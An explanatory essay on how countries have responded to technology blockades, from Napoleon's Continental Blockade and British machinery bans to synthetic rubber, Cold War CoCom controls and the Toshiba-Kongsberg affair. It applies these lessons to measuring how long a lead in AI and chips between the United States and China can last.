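# How nations have worked around technology blockades, and how long a lead in AI can last

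## What a technology blockade is, and how a lead is measured

A technology blockade is the deliberate denial of a technology to a country. A navy may stop shipments, a government may ban trade outright, or a firm may refuse to sell. Export control laws require a licence to sell listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, and officials may refuse to grant one. States have used such measures since at least the Napoleonic wars, usually to keep a military or commercial advantage over a rival.

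The historical record gives no single figure for how long a blockade delays its target. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) reviewed controls on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, during and after the Cold War. They found that in efforts since the Cold War to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and also spurred them to develop the technology at home. "Slowed" could mean a delay of two years or of thirty, and the difference matters greatly to the country imposing the controls.

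A country acting alone can deny a buyer only what nobody else sells. If a supplier outside the blockade offers the same or an equivalent good, which export officials call foreign availability, the buyer loses little more than time and some money. Gallagher and colleagues point out that the more widely the advanced forms of a technology have spread, the more parties must join a control for it to work. Controls are easier to apply early, when few people hold the technology, but agreement on them is harder to reach then because nobody knows quite what the technology will be good for.

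### What a blockade can deny

A supplier can withhold several kinds of technology separately. In a 1982 paper on Soviet acquisitions, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) counted know-how, critical materials, key equipment for manufacturing and testing, and end products as technology.

Finished goods are usually the easiest to replace. The buyer can find another seller, go through a middleman, draw on stocks or accept a more expensive or lower-quality substitute. Engineers can also take apart a single unit to work out how it was built, which is called reverse engineering. Soviet engineers copied an entire American bomber this way after the Second World War and put it into production as the Tu-4. But occasional smuggling cannot supply an economy that needs millions of units of a good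 or wears them out quickly.

Replacing a blocked material depends on geology or climate as much as skill. A country that lacks the ore, or the climate for the crop, has to stockpile, recycle, find a new source or develop a chemical substitute. Stockpiles delay the effect, so cutting off a material may seem harmless for a year and then halt a whole industry. Where a material or component has few sources, Gallagher and colleagues consider it feasible to control the flow at a choke point, a step in the supply chain that few firms can perform.

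Machines that make goods are harder to do without than the goods themselves, because one machine yields output for years. To replace it, the buyer must first master toolmaking, a second industry whose own suppliers may be covered by the same blockade. But a machine that gets past the controls can also supply the buyer for years. According to the CIA paper, the Soviet Union bought large amounts of Western chip-making equipment in the 1970s, some legally and some not, and this enabled it to build its own military microelectronics industry in a short time.

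How well a blockade can withhold knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Drawings, formulas and software are nearly impossible to deny to a rival, because they are easy to copy and cannot be recalled once they are out. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that attempts to deny access to a technology made almost entirely of software are likely to fail. Tacit knowledge, the skill held by people and teams that drawings and samples do not convey, is nearly impossible to steal. A follower has to hire people who have it or relearn it by trial and error. Gallagher and colleagues also identify facilities and expertise as the main determinants of how long domestic development takes, however plentiful the materials are.

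American policy was slow to reflect this distinction. According to *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report on technology transfer to the Soviet Union, critics of the export controls of the 1970s thought they focused too much on products and too little on skills, techniques and know-how. Congress responded with the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ordered a new review procedure for whole classes of "critical" technologies. Today the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the main American list of dual-use items, the Commerce Control List, which covers commodities, software and technology.

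### One specimen, volume production and parity

People who disagree about whether a blockade "failed" often agree on the facts but judge failure by different achievements. The easiest is making one working example, which shows that a country's engineers can build the technology once, whatever the cost. Producing it in quantity at a tolerable cost is much harder, because it requires reliable suppliers, trained workers, and a process that yields far more good units than bad ones. Matching the frontier, the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date, is harder still, because the leader keeps improving while the follower works to catch up.

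Whether the Tu-4 succeeded depends on the measure. The Soviet Union built a working bomber and put it into production, but it did not reach parity with the United States, because American firms were flying jet bombers before the end of the 1940s.

Which achievement should count depends on what the technology is for. A handful of nuclear weapons changes every neighbour's calculations, so most of the benefit of a control on nuclear technology comes from delaying the first bomb. A single advanced chip made in a laboratory changes almost nothing, so the better measure for chips is how many good ones a factory can make in a month and what each one costs. Gallagher and colleagues' finding that denial rarely stopped determined states is about acquisition. It is compatible with a follower acquiring the technology, paying several times the going price and never catching up.

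### What a stranger needs to know about AI

An AI model of the kind now in dispute between the United States and China consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training, an automatic procedure that runs through enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. Training uses compute, the processing power of advanced chips working together in data centres. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic study of how rival powers might agree to pause AI development, Gan (2026) stresses that a laboratory uses the same chips for everything it does. Chips that are answering customers' questions are not available for training the next model or for safety research.

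Developers also make algorithmic progress, finding methods that yield a more capable model from the same compute. A shortage of chips therefore does not slow a follower proportionally. In Gan's model, four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research at a given level of capability, so a follower with a quarter of the chips would do its own research at half the speed. That ratio is an illustrative assumption, and the true slowdown could be larger or smaller.

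A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Some developers publish their weights, and these models are called open-weight. The research group Epoch AI tracks them on its page *Open-weight models* and counts some among the most powerful AI systems in the world. Other developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet.

AI involves all four objects of denial. Chips are finished goods that require specialised materials and machines, and methods and weights are knowledge. In 2023 Gallagher and colleagues supposed that the most powerful interested parties would regard denial-based controls on AI as neither feasible nor desirable. Washington had already begun to restrict the hardware. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defends that choice. In its scenario China tries to steal algorithmic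 secrets and weights, yet remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. The best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. The scenario is a forecast and proves nothing about what will happen, but it identifies the central question of whether scarce chips hold a follower back more than leaked knowledge helps it.

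Copying also changes the usual order of achievements. An aircraft industry takes years to go from one specimen to many, but whoever obtains one set of a model's weights can make a thousand copies the same day. Running those copies for millions of users still takes chips. Parity remains as hard to reach as in any other field. A writer for the newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep opening up new and more valuable tasks.

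The follower may not want parity. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for use in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. A country with that goal may be content with good models in wide use, even if somebody else's are better.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

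The distance between a follower and a moving frontier can differ by a factor of two or more depending on the unit used to measure it. Gan distinguishes three measures. The capability gap is the difference in performance between leader and follower on the same date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped improving.

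Suppose the leader scores 160 on some index and the follower 100, and each gains 10 points a month. The capability gap is 60 points. The leader was at 100 six months ago, so the calendar lag is six months.

Catch-up time depends on where the follower's progress comes from. Suppose 2 of the follower's 10 points a month come from its own research and 8 from diffusion, the passage of knowledge from the leader to others. Suppose also, as in Gan's model, that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, here 8 points of the initial 60. If the leader stops, the follower gains 10 points a month at first, then slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to learn from the leader. It gains 6 points a month when it is 30 points behind and 4 when it is 15 behind. The first half of the gap takes a little under four months to close and the second half more than eight, so the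 catch-up time is about 12 months, twice the six-month lag.

For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, the general formula is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where T is the catch-up time in months, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. In the example δ is 8/60 and u is 8/2, or 4, which gives 7.5 × ln 5, or 12.1 months.

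The follower would have reached 160 sooner, in six months, if the leader had kept advancing, because it would have had more to learn from. Other followers with the same gap and lag could take very different times to catch a leader that halts. One that made all 10 points a month through its own research would need six months. One that made only 2 points a month through its own research, and lost all diffusion on the day the leader stopped, would need 30 months.

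The gap is the simplest of the three measures to compute and the hardest to interpret, because a point on an index has no inherent meaning. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index. To put that number in context, Epoch compares it with the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and also reports an average lag of four months. A lag is easier to understand, but it describes the past and depends on when companies choose to release their models.

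Of the three measures, catch-up time comes closest to what a government wants to know when it considers slowing down. It is also the only one that nobody can observe while the leader keeps moving, so analysts have to derive it from a model. Gan's scenario pairs a six-month lag with a 12-month catch-up time, but both figures are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. The share of progress due to diffusion, about 80 per cent, is calculated from those figures, not measured. Catch-up time also shortens as the follower's compute grows, even if the gap stays the same.

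As of December 2026, American companies lead in AI, followed by Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the leading publicly available model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the strongest Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 31 index points and 93 days behind on 3 December.

Kimi shows how quickly a model that nearly matches the best can fall behind as the frontier advances. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored 55 on a different index, against 58 for the best model then available. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag by Raschka's method was 64 days. Over the next 29 days it grew to 93 days because the model stayed the same while time passed.

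## Substitutes for blockaded goods, from cotton yarn to synthetic rubber

A blockade on a good works much like a steep tariff. Supply falls, the price rises, and processes that used to lose money become profitable. Suppose an imported good sells for 10 and a domestic substitute costs 16 to produce, so nobody produces it. If a blockade raises the price to 20, a domestic producer can earn 4 on each unit, but has to build a plant first. If the plant costs 12 for each unit of yearly output, the owner needs three years of blockade to recover the money, and will not build if they expect peace in two.

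A government can take over that risk by guaranteeing a price or promising to buy the output. Once the plant is running, costs usually fall as workers gain experience and producers abandon the worst methods. If trade resumes and imports return at 10, a producer who has by then cut costs from 16 to 9 can survive, but one who has only reached 14 will close unless the government keeps the imports out. The infant industry argument holds that governments should shelter an industry until it can compete. It is hard to test because governments may choose to shelter industries that would have succeeded anyway.

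### French cotton spinning under Napoleon

Napoleon's Continental Blockade of 1806 is an unusually clean test of how an industry responds when foreign goods are cut off. Napoleon closed the ports of Europe to British goods to weaken Britain's economy. Although France was keeping the goods out of its own market, the effect on French cotton spinners was much the same as if Britain had refused to sell. British machine-spun yarn became scarce and expensive. This was a great relief to the French industry, whose own yarn had cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

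British goods still got through the blockade, but more easily in some regions than in others. Direct shipping between Britain and the French Empire almost stopped, but smugglers worked from Helgoland and Gothenburg in the north and from Gibraltar and Malta in the south, and after 1808 the Spanish revolt opened a land route over the Pyrenees. Northern France had been closest to British suppliers, but their yarn now reached it only by long and costly detours, while the cost of reaching the south changed far less. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference as a natural experiment. All the regions had the same government and were part of the same war, but some received much more protection than others, for reasons unrelated to cotton.

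To measure the protection, Juhász (2015), in the working-paper version of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, traced the trade routes from ship movements in a London shipping newspaper. She converted each route into an effective distance, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land. The average French department, the country's main administrative district, went from 379 effective kilometres from London to 1,055. The main equation is

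S = α + δ + γ ln D + ε

where S is the number of mechanised spindles per thousand inhabitants in a department in a given year and D is its effective distance from London. The term α absorbs whatever is permanently different about the department, δ absorbs whatever happened to all departments at once, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of γ is 33.11. A department whose effective distance doubled therefore gained about 23 more spindles per thousand inhabitants than one whose distance stayed the same.

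Moving from a lightly protected department (the 25th percentile) to a heavily protected one (the 75th) predicts an increase in cotton-spinning capacity about as large as the average department's capacity in 1812. Across the Empire, spindles rose from 380,000 in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. Growth was greatest along the English Channel, while many southern departments stagnated and some modern firms there went bankrupt. Juhász found no similar shift in wool spinning or leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt. This makes it less likely that the north was simply doing better in every industry.

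Much of the gain lasted after the blockade ended. For each extra spindle a region had because of protection in 1812, it had two to three extra in 1840 and five to six in 1887. The national stock grew roughly threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the protected regions roughly kept their head start as the industry expanded. They also had higher industrial value added per head in 1860, but this wider advantage was no longer detectable by 1896.

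Export figures suggest that at least some French cotton firms had become competitive enough to sell abroad. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, but by 1828 they made up 7.5 per cent of its exports. The survival of French spinners in their home market proves little, because France and Britain put up trade barriers against each other after the wars, so the spinners were still protected from British competition.

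French mills were still far behind Britain's. The economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, notes that "mechanised" in this research includes hand-cranked machines with several spindles, and quotes an account of Normandy in which most firms still depended on old, semi-automatic equipment decades later. Juhász agrees that most French firms probably used hand-powered machines during the wars. The mills also took a long time to learn how to run a factory. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024), in *Technology adoption and productivity growth*, found that French cotton mills started with low and very uneven productivity and reorganised by trial and error. In their earlier working paper (2020), they traced the later growth in productivity mainly to the disappearance of the worst plants. By the previous section's standards,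 the blockade gave France volume production within about a decade, but not parity.

### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

Britain had its own technology blockade in these years, and a much more deliberate one. Parliament had passed a series of statutes forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export textile machinery. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces these statutes back to 1695. An official notice in The Gazette extended the penalties to anyone who packed for export a machine or tool used in making cotton, steel or iron goods, any part of one, or even "any Models or Plans thereof". Half the money from forfeitures went to whoever brought the case.

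The designs still got out, largely because people carried them. The French state paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders before the Revolution, and private firms recruited their own. One Toulouse entrepreneur hired 12 engineers from Britain to build a water-powered mill. When they finished, a firm in Aix hired three of them and a firm in the Gironde hired another. Bensimon (2023), in *Artisans Abroad*, estimates that around 1,000 British artisans moved to France in the eighteenth century. William Cockerill, a Lancashire worker, tried Sweden and Russia before settling in Belgium, where he and his son John built textile machines. By the late 1830s the family firm employed more than 2,000 people.

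Jeremy concludes from Board of Trade records that the bans became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, wrote home in 1817 that customs officers in Boston had asked how he got his cutlery tools out of England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse that blamed whoever imposed the oath, and they laughed and let him through. By May 1824, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a committee was considering whether to let artisans leave and machinery be exported. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans that year but kept the ban on machinery until 1843, although the Board of Trade licensed many machinery exports from 1825.

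The bans did have some effect. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies, the early multi-spindle machines, and Britain had 18,000. A thousand emigrants over a century could set up mills and train their first workers, but they could not give a whole industry the experience that British workers gained on the job. The American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), describes Britain as having kept most of its skilled workers at home.

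French spies and recruiters had brought in the machines and some of the people by the late 1780s, but mechanised spinning stayed small for about another fifteen years, until British yarn became expensive. A French industry needed protected demand to be worth building, as well as the leaked know-how that made it possible. Juhász similarly qualifies her own result, warning that protection can be "an extremely blunt tool" where the underlying conditions for an industry are missing.

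### Nitrates, fuel and rubber

The major chemical substitutes of the twentieth century followed the same sequence but cost far more. In each case, scientists had worked out the essential chemistry before the blockade began, and the government then paid for production on a scale no private investor would have risked.

When Germany went to war in 1914, it depended on sodium nitrate from Chile for both fertiliser and explosives, and the Royal Navy cut off the supply. Air is mostly nitrogen, but in a form that neither crops nor explosives factories can use directly. Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia under high pressure over a catalyst, and Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF had turned this into an industrial process. BASF's plant at Oppau opened in September 1913 to make fertiliser. Explosives required one more step, burning the ammonia to make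 nitric acid. Wilhelm Ostwald had patented that process in 1902, but nobody had yet carried it out on the scale the army needed.

BASF took on that step in the autumn of 1914, and by May 1915 Oppau was producing nitrates in volume. Stocks, including nitrate captured at Antwerp, helped cover the gap. Construction of a second, larger plant began at Leuna in 1916, and it produced its first ammonia in April 1917. By 1918 the two plants were fixing on the order of 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, close to the amount in Germany's pre-war imports from Chile. A rival process added to this supply, but farms still went badly short because the army came first. Synthetic nitrogen was the great success among wartime substitutes on cost. Oppau had been a commercial venture before the war, and in the 1920s and 1930s synthetic ammonia undercut Chilean nitrate and took most of its market.

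Synthetic fuel never passed that test. In 1913 Friedrich Bergius patented a way to turn coal into oil using hydrogen under high pressure, and in the 1920s Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch found a way to do it by first turning the coal into gas. The chemical combine IG Farben, which BASF had joined, began making petrol from coal at Leuna in 1927, but the world oil price then collapsed. The project survived because the Nazi government, which expected a blockade, signed a contract in December 1933 that guaranteed IG Farben 18.5 pfennigs a litre, more than three times the world price.

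With that guarantee and heavy state investment after 1936, the German plants were producing about 316,000 tonnes a month by the spring of 1944. They supplied roughly half of Germany's oil and more than nine-tenths of its aviation petrol. This came 17 years after the first petrol at Leuna and a little over ten years after the contract. The plants were large, fixed and easy to find. Allied bombers began attacking them systematically in May 1944, and by September monthly output had fallen to about 17,000 tonnes. After the war, synthetic fuel from coal could not compete with cheap imported crude, and it lasted mainly where a government had political reasons to keep paying for it.

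The American rubber programme was the fastest of the three. The United States used more than 600,000 tons of natural rubber a year, nearly all of it from South-East Asia, and Japan overran the main plantations within months of attacking Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The replacement was a compound of butadiene and styrene, both of which manufacturers could make from petroleum (butadiene also from grain alcohol). Chemists at the German company IG Farben had developed it in 1929. Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American rights from IG Farben, but the company had shared little of its manufacturing experience. Within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil and the four big tyre companies agreed to share their patents and technical information under government direction.

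American factories made 231 tons of this general-purpose rubber in 1941 and about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. Total synthetic output in 1944 was over 700,000 tons, more than all the rubber the country had used in 1940. The federal government spent about $700 million on the plants. Soon after the war it sold the rubber for 18.5 cents a pound, close to the roughly 20 cents that natural rubber had cost before the war. Rubber made from grain alcohol during the war had cost considerably more to produce. Large truck tyres still needed some natural rubber because the synthetic kind overheated. After 1945 the government required manufacturers to keep using a minimum amount of synthetic rubber. It sold the plants to private companies in 1955, by which time the plants could compete.

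The rubber programme moved quickly in good part because the United States had advantages that few blockaded countries have. It had the world's largest oil industry to supply the raw materials and a rubber stockpile equal to most of a year's consumption, and its factories were not being bombed.

### Whether necessity breeds invention

These three programmes show that a blockade can push a country to put known science into practice, but none shows that it produces new science. Britain's cotton shortage in the 1860s is a better test of whether a blockade leads to invention, because mill owners faced a problem that existing machines could not solve and the government left them to solve it themselves.

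In 1860 Britain got 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. The American Civil War and the naval blockade of the Southern ports cut the American supply sharply, and British textile output fell by as much as half. Indian cotton was the only large alternative, but it was dirty and its small seeds clung to the fibre. American-style gins, which remove the seeds, tended to chop up the fibres. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2015) examines whether inventors responded. The 2014 manuscript of the paper identifies three kinds of machine as most important for Indian cotton: gins, the openers and scutchers that loosen and clean the fibre, and carding machines that remove dirt. It compares patents for these machines with patents for 19 other kinds of preparation and spinning technology.

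The three technologies accounted for about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents in this group before the war, and their share rose above 15 per cent during it. Hanlon's main estimate implies that their patents roughly tripled relative to those for the other technologies. Patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a renewal fee also increased, so the rise was not limited to trivial filings. The machines also seem to have reduced waste. By Hanlon's rough calculation, mills wasted about 22 per cent of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent in 1866–68.

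Inventors moved first where they already had experience. British firms had long made carding machines, and patents for these rose earliest, often for parts that mills could fit to existing equipment. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines during the war. The firm had never made cotton gins before, and it went through four gin designs in about four years. Gin patents did not peak until 1863–64.

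This is good evidence that a shortage changes what people invent, but weaker evidence that it makes them more inventive. Patents for weaving and finishing did not rise, nor did patents in other industries, and by 1867 the three Indian-cotton technologies were back to 6 per cent of the patents in their group. Protected demand may have a longer-lasting effect. *Imperial Threads*, a study of Spanish patents, found that privileged access to colonial markets led inventors to work on cotton, and that much of the extra patenting came after Spain lost the colonies in 1898. But Spanish inventors, like Lancashire's, could learn from the rest of the world throughout.

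The First World War, and then a boycott of German and Austrian scientists that lasted until 1926, split the scientific world into two camps. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examined the effects, using evidence that included date stamps on journals in Harvard's library. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists did not know about the new research and were not simply refusing to credit it.

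The economists tested whether this mattered by comparing scientists who had relied on foreign work with those who had not. American biochemists had depended heavily on research from Germany, the leader in their field, while American biologists had depended on it much less. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists cut off from frontier research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The losses were largest among the most productive scientists and among those who had relied on the top 1 per cent of foreign research by citations. The latter group's losses were at least twice as large as those of scientists who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent.

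These losses are relative, so they cannot show how far science as a whole fell behind. But the pattern is hard to attribute to general wartime disruption, because it holds when the comparison allows for shocks specific to each camp and field, and when it leaves out the chemists, who did the most weapons work. The American biochemists' losses also suggest that denying knowledge to a rival can harm the side that does it, since their side organised the boycott.

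Hanlon's result and that of Iaria and colleagues are consistent once a blockade's effect on demand is separated from its effect on knowledge. Suppose a research project costs 5, has a 30 per cent chance of success and would earn 10 if it succeeded. Its expected return is 3, so nobody starts it. A blockade on the finished product might raise the earnings from success to 30 and the expected return to 9, which makes the project worthwhile. But if the blockade also cuts researchers off from foreign work and lowers their chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected return falls back to 3 and the project is abandoned. If only the knowledge is cut off and the goods stay on sale, success still earns 10 and the expected return falls to 1. Whether chip controls speed up Chinese innovation therefore depends on how much foreign knowledge still reaches Chinese researchers.

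Machines are a more complicated case than other goods because people can also learn from studying them. A country denied machines has a stronger reason to build its own, but fewer examples to learn from. French machine builders were in that position for decades, and the Britons they hired taught them some of what they could have learned from the machines.

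## Getting denied technology from abroad: purchase, espionage and copying

Developing a substitute takes years, so a country denied a technology will usually also try to get hold of the original. Throughout the Cold War, the Soviet Union bought what Western firms would sell, used middlemen to get much of what they would not, stole documents and samples, and copied what it obtained. By the end it had a formidable arsenal but was still years behind in computers and chips. Analysts disagree about how much of that lag Western export controls caused.

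### A gentlemen's agreement in Paris

The United States and its allies coordinated those controls from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, with Australia joining near the end. CoCom kept three unpublished lists of goods to withhold from communist countries, covering atomic energy, munitions and dual-use items. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that the early lists even included typewriters.

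*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as having almost no power of its own. No treaty bound the members, any new restriction needed unanimous agreement, and each government applied the rules under its own laws. CoCom had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000. Before 1976 it had no computer system and no military advisers.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that exceptions ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States asked for many of them, and other members followed its example. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball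 bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. American licensing was not especially strict either. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) cites Senate evidence that the Commerce Department denied fewer than 5 per cent of the licence applications it received in 1978 for exports to the Soviet Union.

Officials often approved a sale based on a promise that the buyer would use the item only for civilian purposes. For large computers, they might also require the seller to keep staff on site and file monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine, which made the seller responsible for reporting its own customer's violations.

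### The Bucy Report

In 1976 a Pentagon task force chaired by Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments, argued that the export control system was protecting the wrong things. Separate groups studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductors for the Bucy Report, formally the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. All four groups concluded that the American lead rested on design and manufacturing know-how, and that finished products revealed little of it.

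The task force ranked 17 ways in which technology moves between countries. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over in working order, ranked highest, followed by licences with extensive teaching, and joint ventures. Trade exhibits, sales literature and products sold without maintenance data ranked lowest. The ranking closely followed how active the seller was. In an active relationship, the buyer asks for specific information, tries it out, runs into trouble and comes back with better questions, often for several years. The legal label "licence" could therefore mislead, since a bare patent licence conveyed almost nothing but one with instruction could convey nearly everything.

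The report made an exception for "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose machines. It also called lead time "extremely perishable", because a follower gains from diffusion as well as from its own work. The task force therefore wanted tight controls on breakthroughs, which few people yet understood, and looser ones on older methods that the follower would soon master anyway. It also wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and spend their time on deals that involved teaching.

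This advice suited Intel, Boeing, Hewlett-Packard and the other companies whose executives had helped write it, since they all had products to sell. Nine years later, the Pentagon disagreed with part of it. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, found that most Soviet collection requests were for hardware, and concluded that protecting dual-use products mattered as much as protecting know-how. The two positions can be reconciled. Bucy's task force was mainly concerned with what teaches a country to design and improve a technology, but a factory manager who needs more chips this year can use an imported machine without understanding how to build one.

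### How the Soviet Union got what it wanted

Much of the Western technology Moscow wanted was legal to buy or free to read. A state committee for science and technology allocated scarce foreign currency to buy uncontrolled technology for military purposes. When it could not get an item openly, it asked the intelligence services to get it, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). Before 1980 the Soviet Union bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material of chips, which was not yet under export control. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents that the Soviet military collection programme obtained each year were unclassified. Studies by NASA and its contractors were especially useful to the engineers designing the Soviet space shuttle.

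Controlled goods usually came through third countries. The Office of the Secretary of Defense identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods to the Soviet bloc. A diverter was typically a businessman who knew the market and worked for a fee or commission. He signed the contract in Moscow, bought the equipment through a front company, giving a false description or a false final customer, and arranged the shipping himself, so Soviet officials ran little risk. One West German diverter, Richard Mueller, had more than 75 firms at one time. In late 1983 he tried to send seven American VAX computers, useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

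Diverters could supply whole production lines. In a single year in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union illegally obtained 30 machines for growing silicon crystals, 99 diffusion furnaces and 10 mask aligners, which position the patterns for a chip's circuits. By the early 1980s it had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, some under export controls and some not. KGB officers helped by bribing customs and trade officials and placing agents inside Western firms.

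Moscow relied more on spies for designs and single samples. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology, and by the mid-1980s it had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. A weapons designer who wanted a particular radar manual or test instrument sent a request to the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw arms production. If the commission approved the request, it set aside money and assigned the job to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU) or another collector. The commission reserved about half a billion roubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for this, and collectors met about a third of the requests each year.

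The Soviet Union estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved its aviation and radar industries five years of development. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, spied for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981 and saved Soviet radar designers about five years as well. Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate such savings, but the Pentagon thought the official totals were, if anything, too low.

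The best-known estimate of how much espionage contributed is from John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, who said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had obtained some 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands. His figure included material that intelligence officers had collected openly, so it overstates the share that was stolen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* gives a similar figure, about 70 per cent, for the KGB and GRU. The Pentagon's 1985 paper, which also counted the East European services, attributed to intelligence services 60 to 70 per cent of all the material collected, but about 90 per cent of what Soviet officials judged most significant.

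The same paper estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics had fallen from between 10 and 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six in 1985, and attributed most of the change to imported equipment. This is the strongest claim anyone has made for the success of Soviet acquisition, but it is shaky. A 1986 CIA report, cited in Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. If the CIA was right, acquisition had narrowed the gap by only a few years. The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, which gave it a reason to stress how much the existing ones had let through.

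### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools for submarine propellers. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and so harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, through a small trading firm, Wako Koeki. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls.

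CoCom barred its members from selling the Soviet bloc machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once, and these could move along nine. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian government that its controls were for that simpler model. Both governments approved the exports. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, where at least two were installed by the end of 1983. Toshiba Machine then sold four smaller five-axis machines for $10.7 million. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the company called them drilling machines, and the Japanese ministry again approved the sale.

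A former Wako Koeki employee exposed the sales, which became a public scandal in 1987. Two senior executives of the parent company resigned, and a member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. A Tokyo court later convicted the firm and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired.

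That penalty was several times the value of the contracts, but it could deter only a firm that expected to be caught. Suppose Toshiba Machine made a 20 per cent profit on its $28.1 million of sales, or $5.6 million. With a $100 million penalty, the deal would still have been profitable on average if the chance of detection was below about one in 18.

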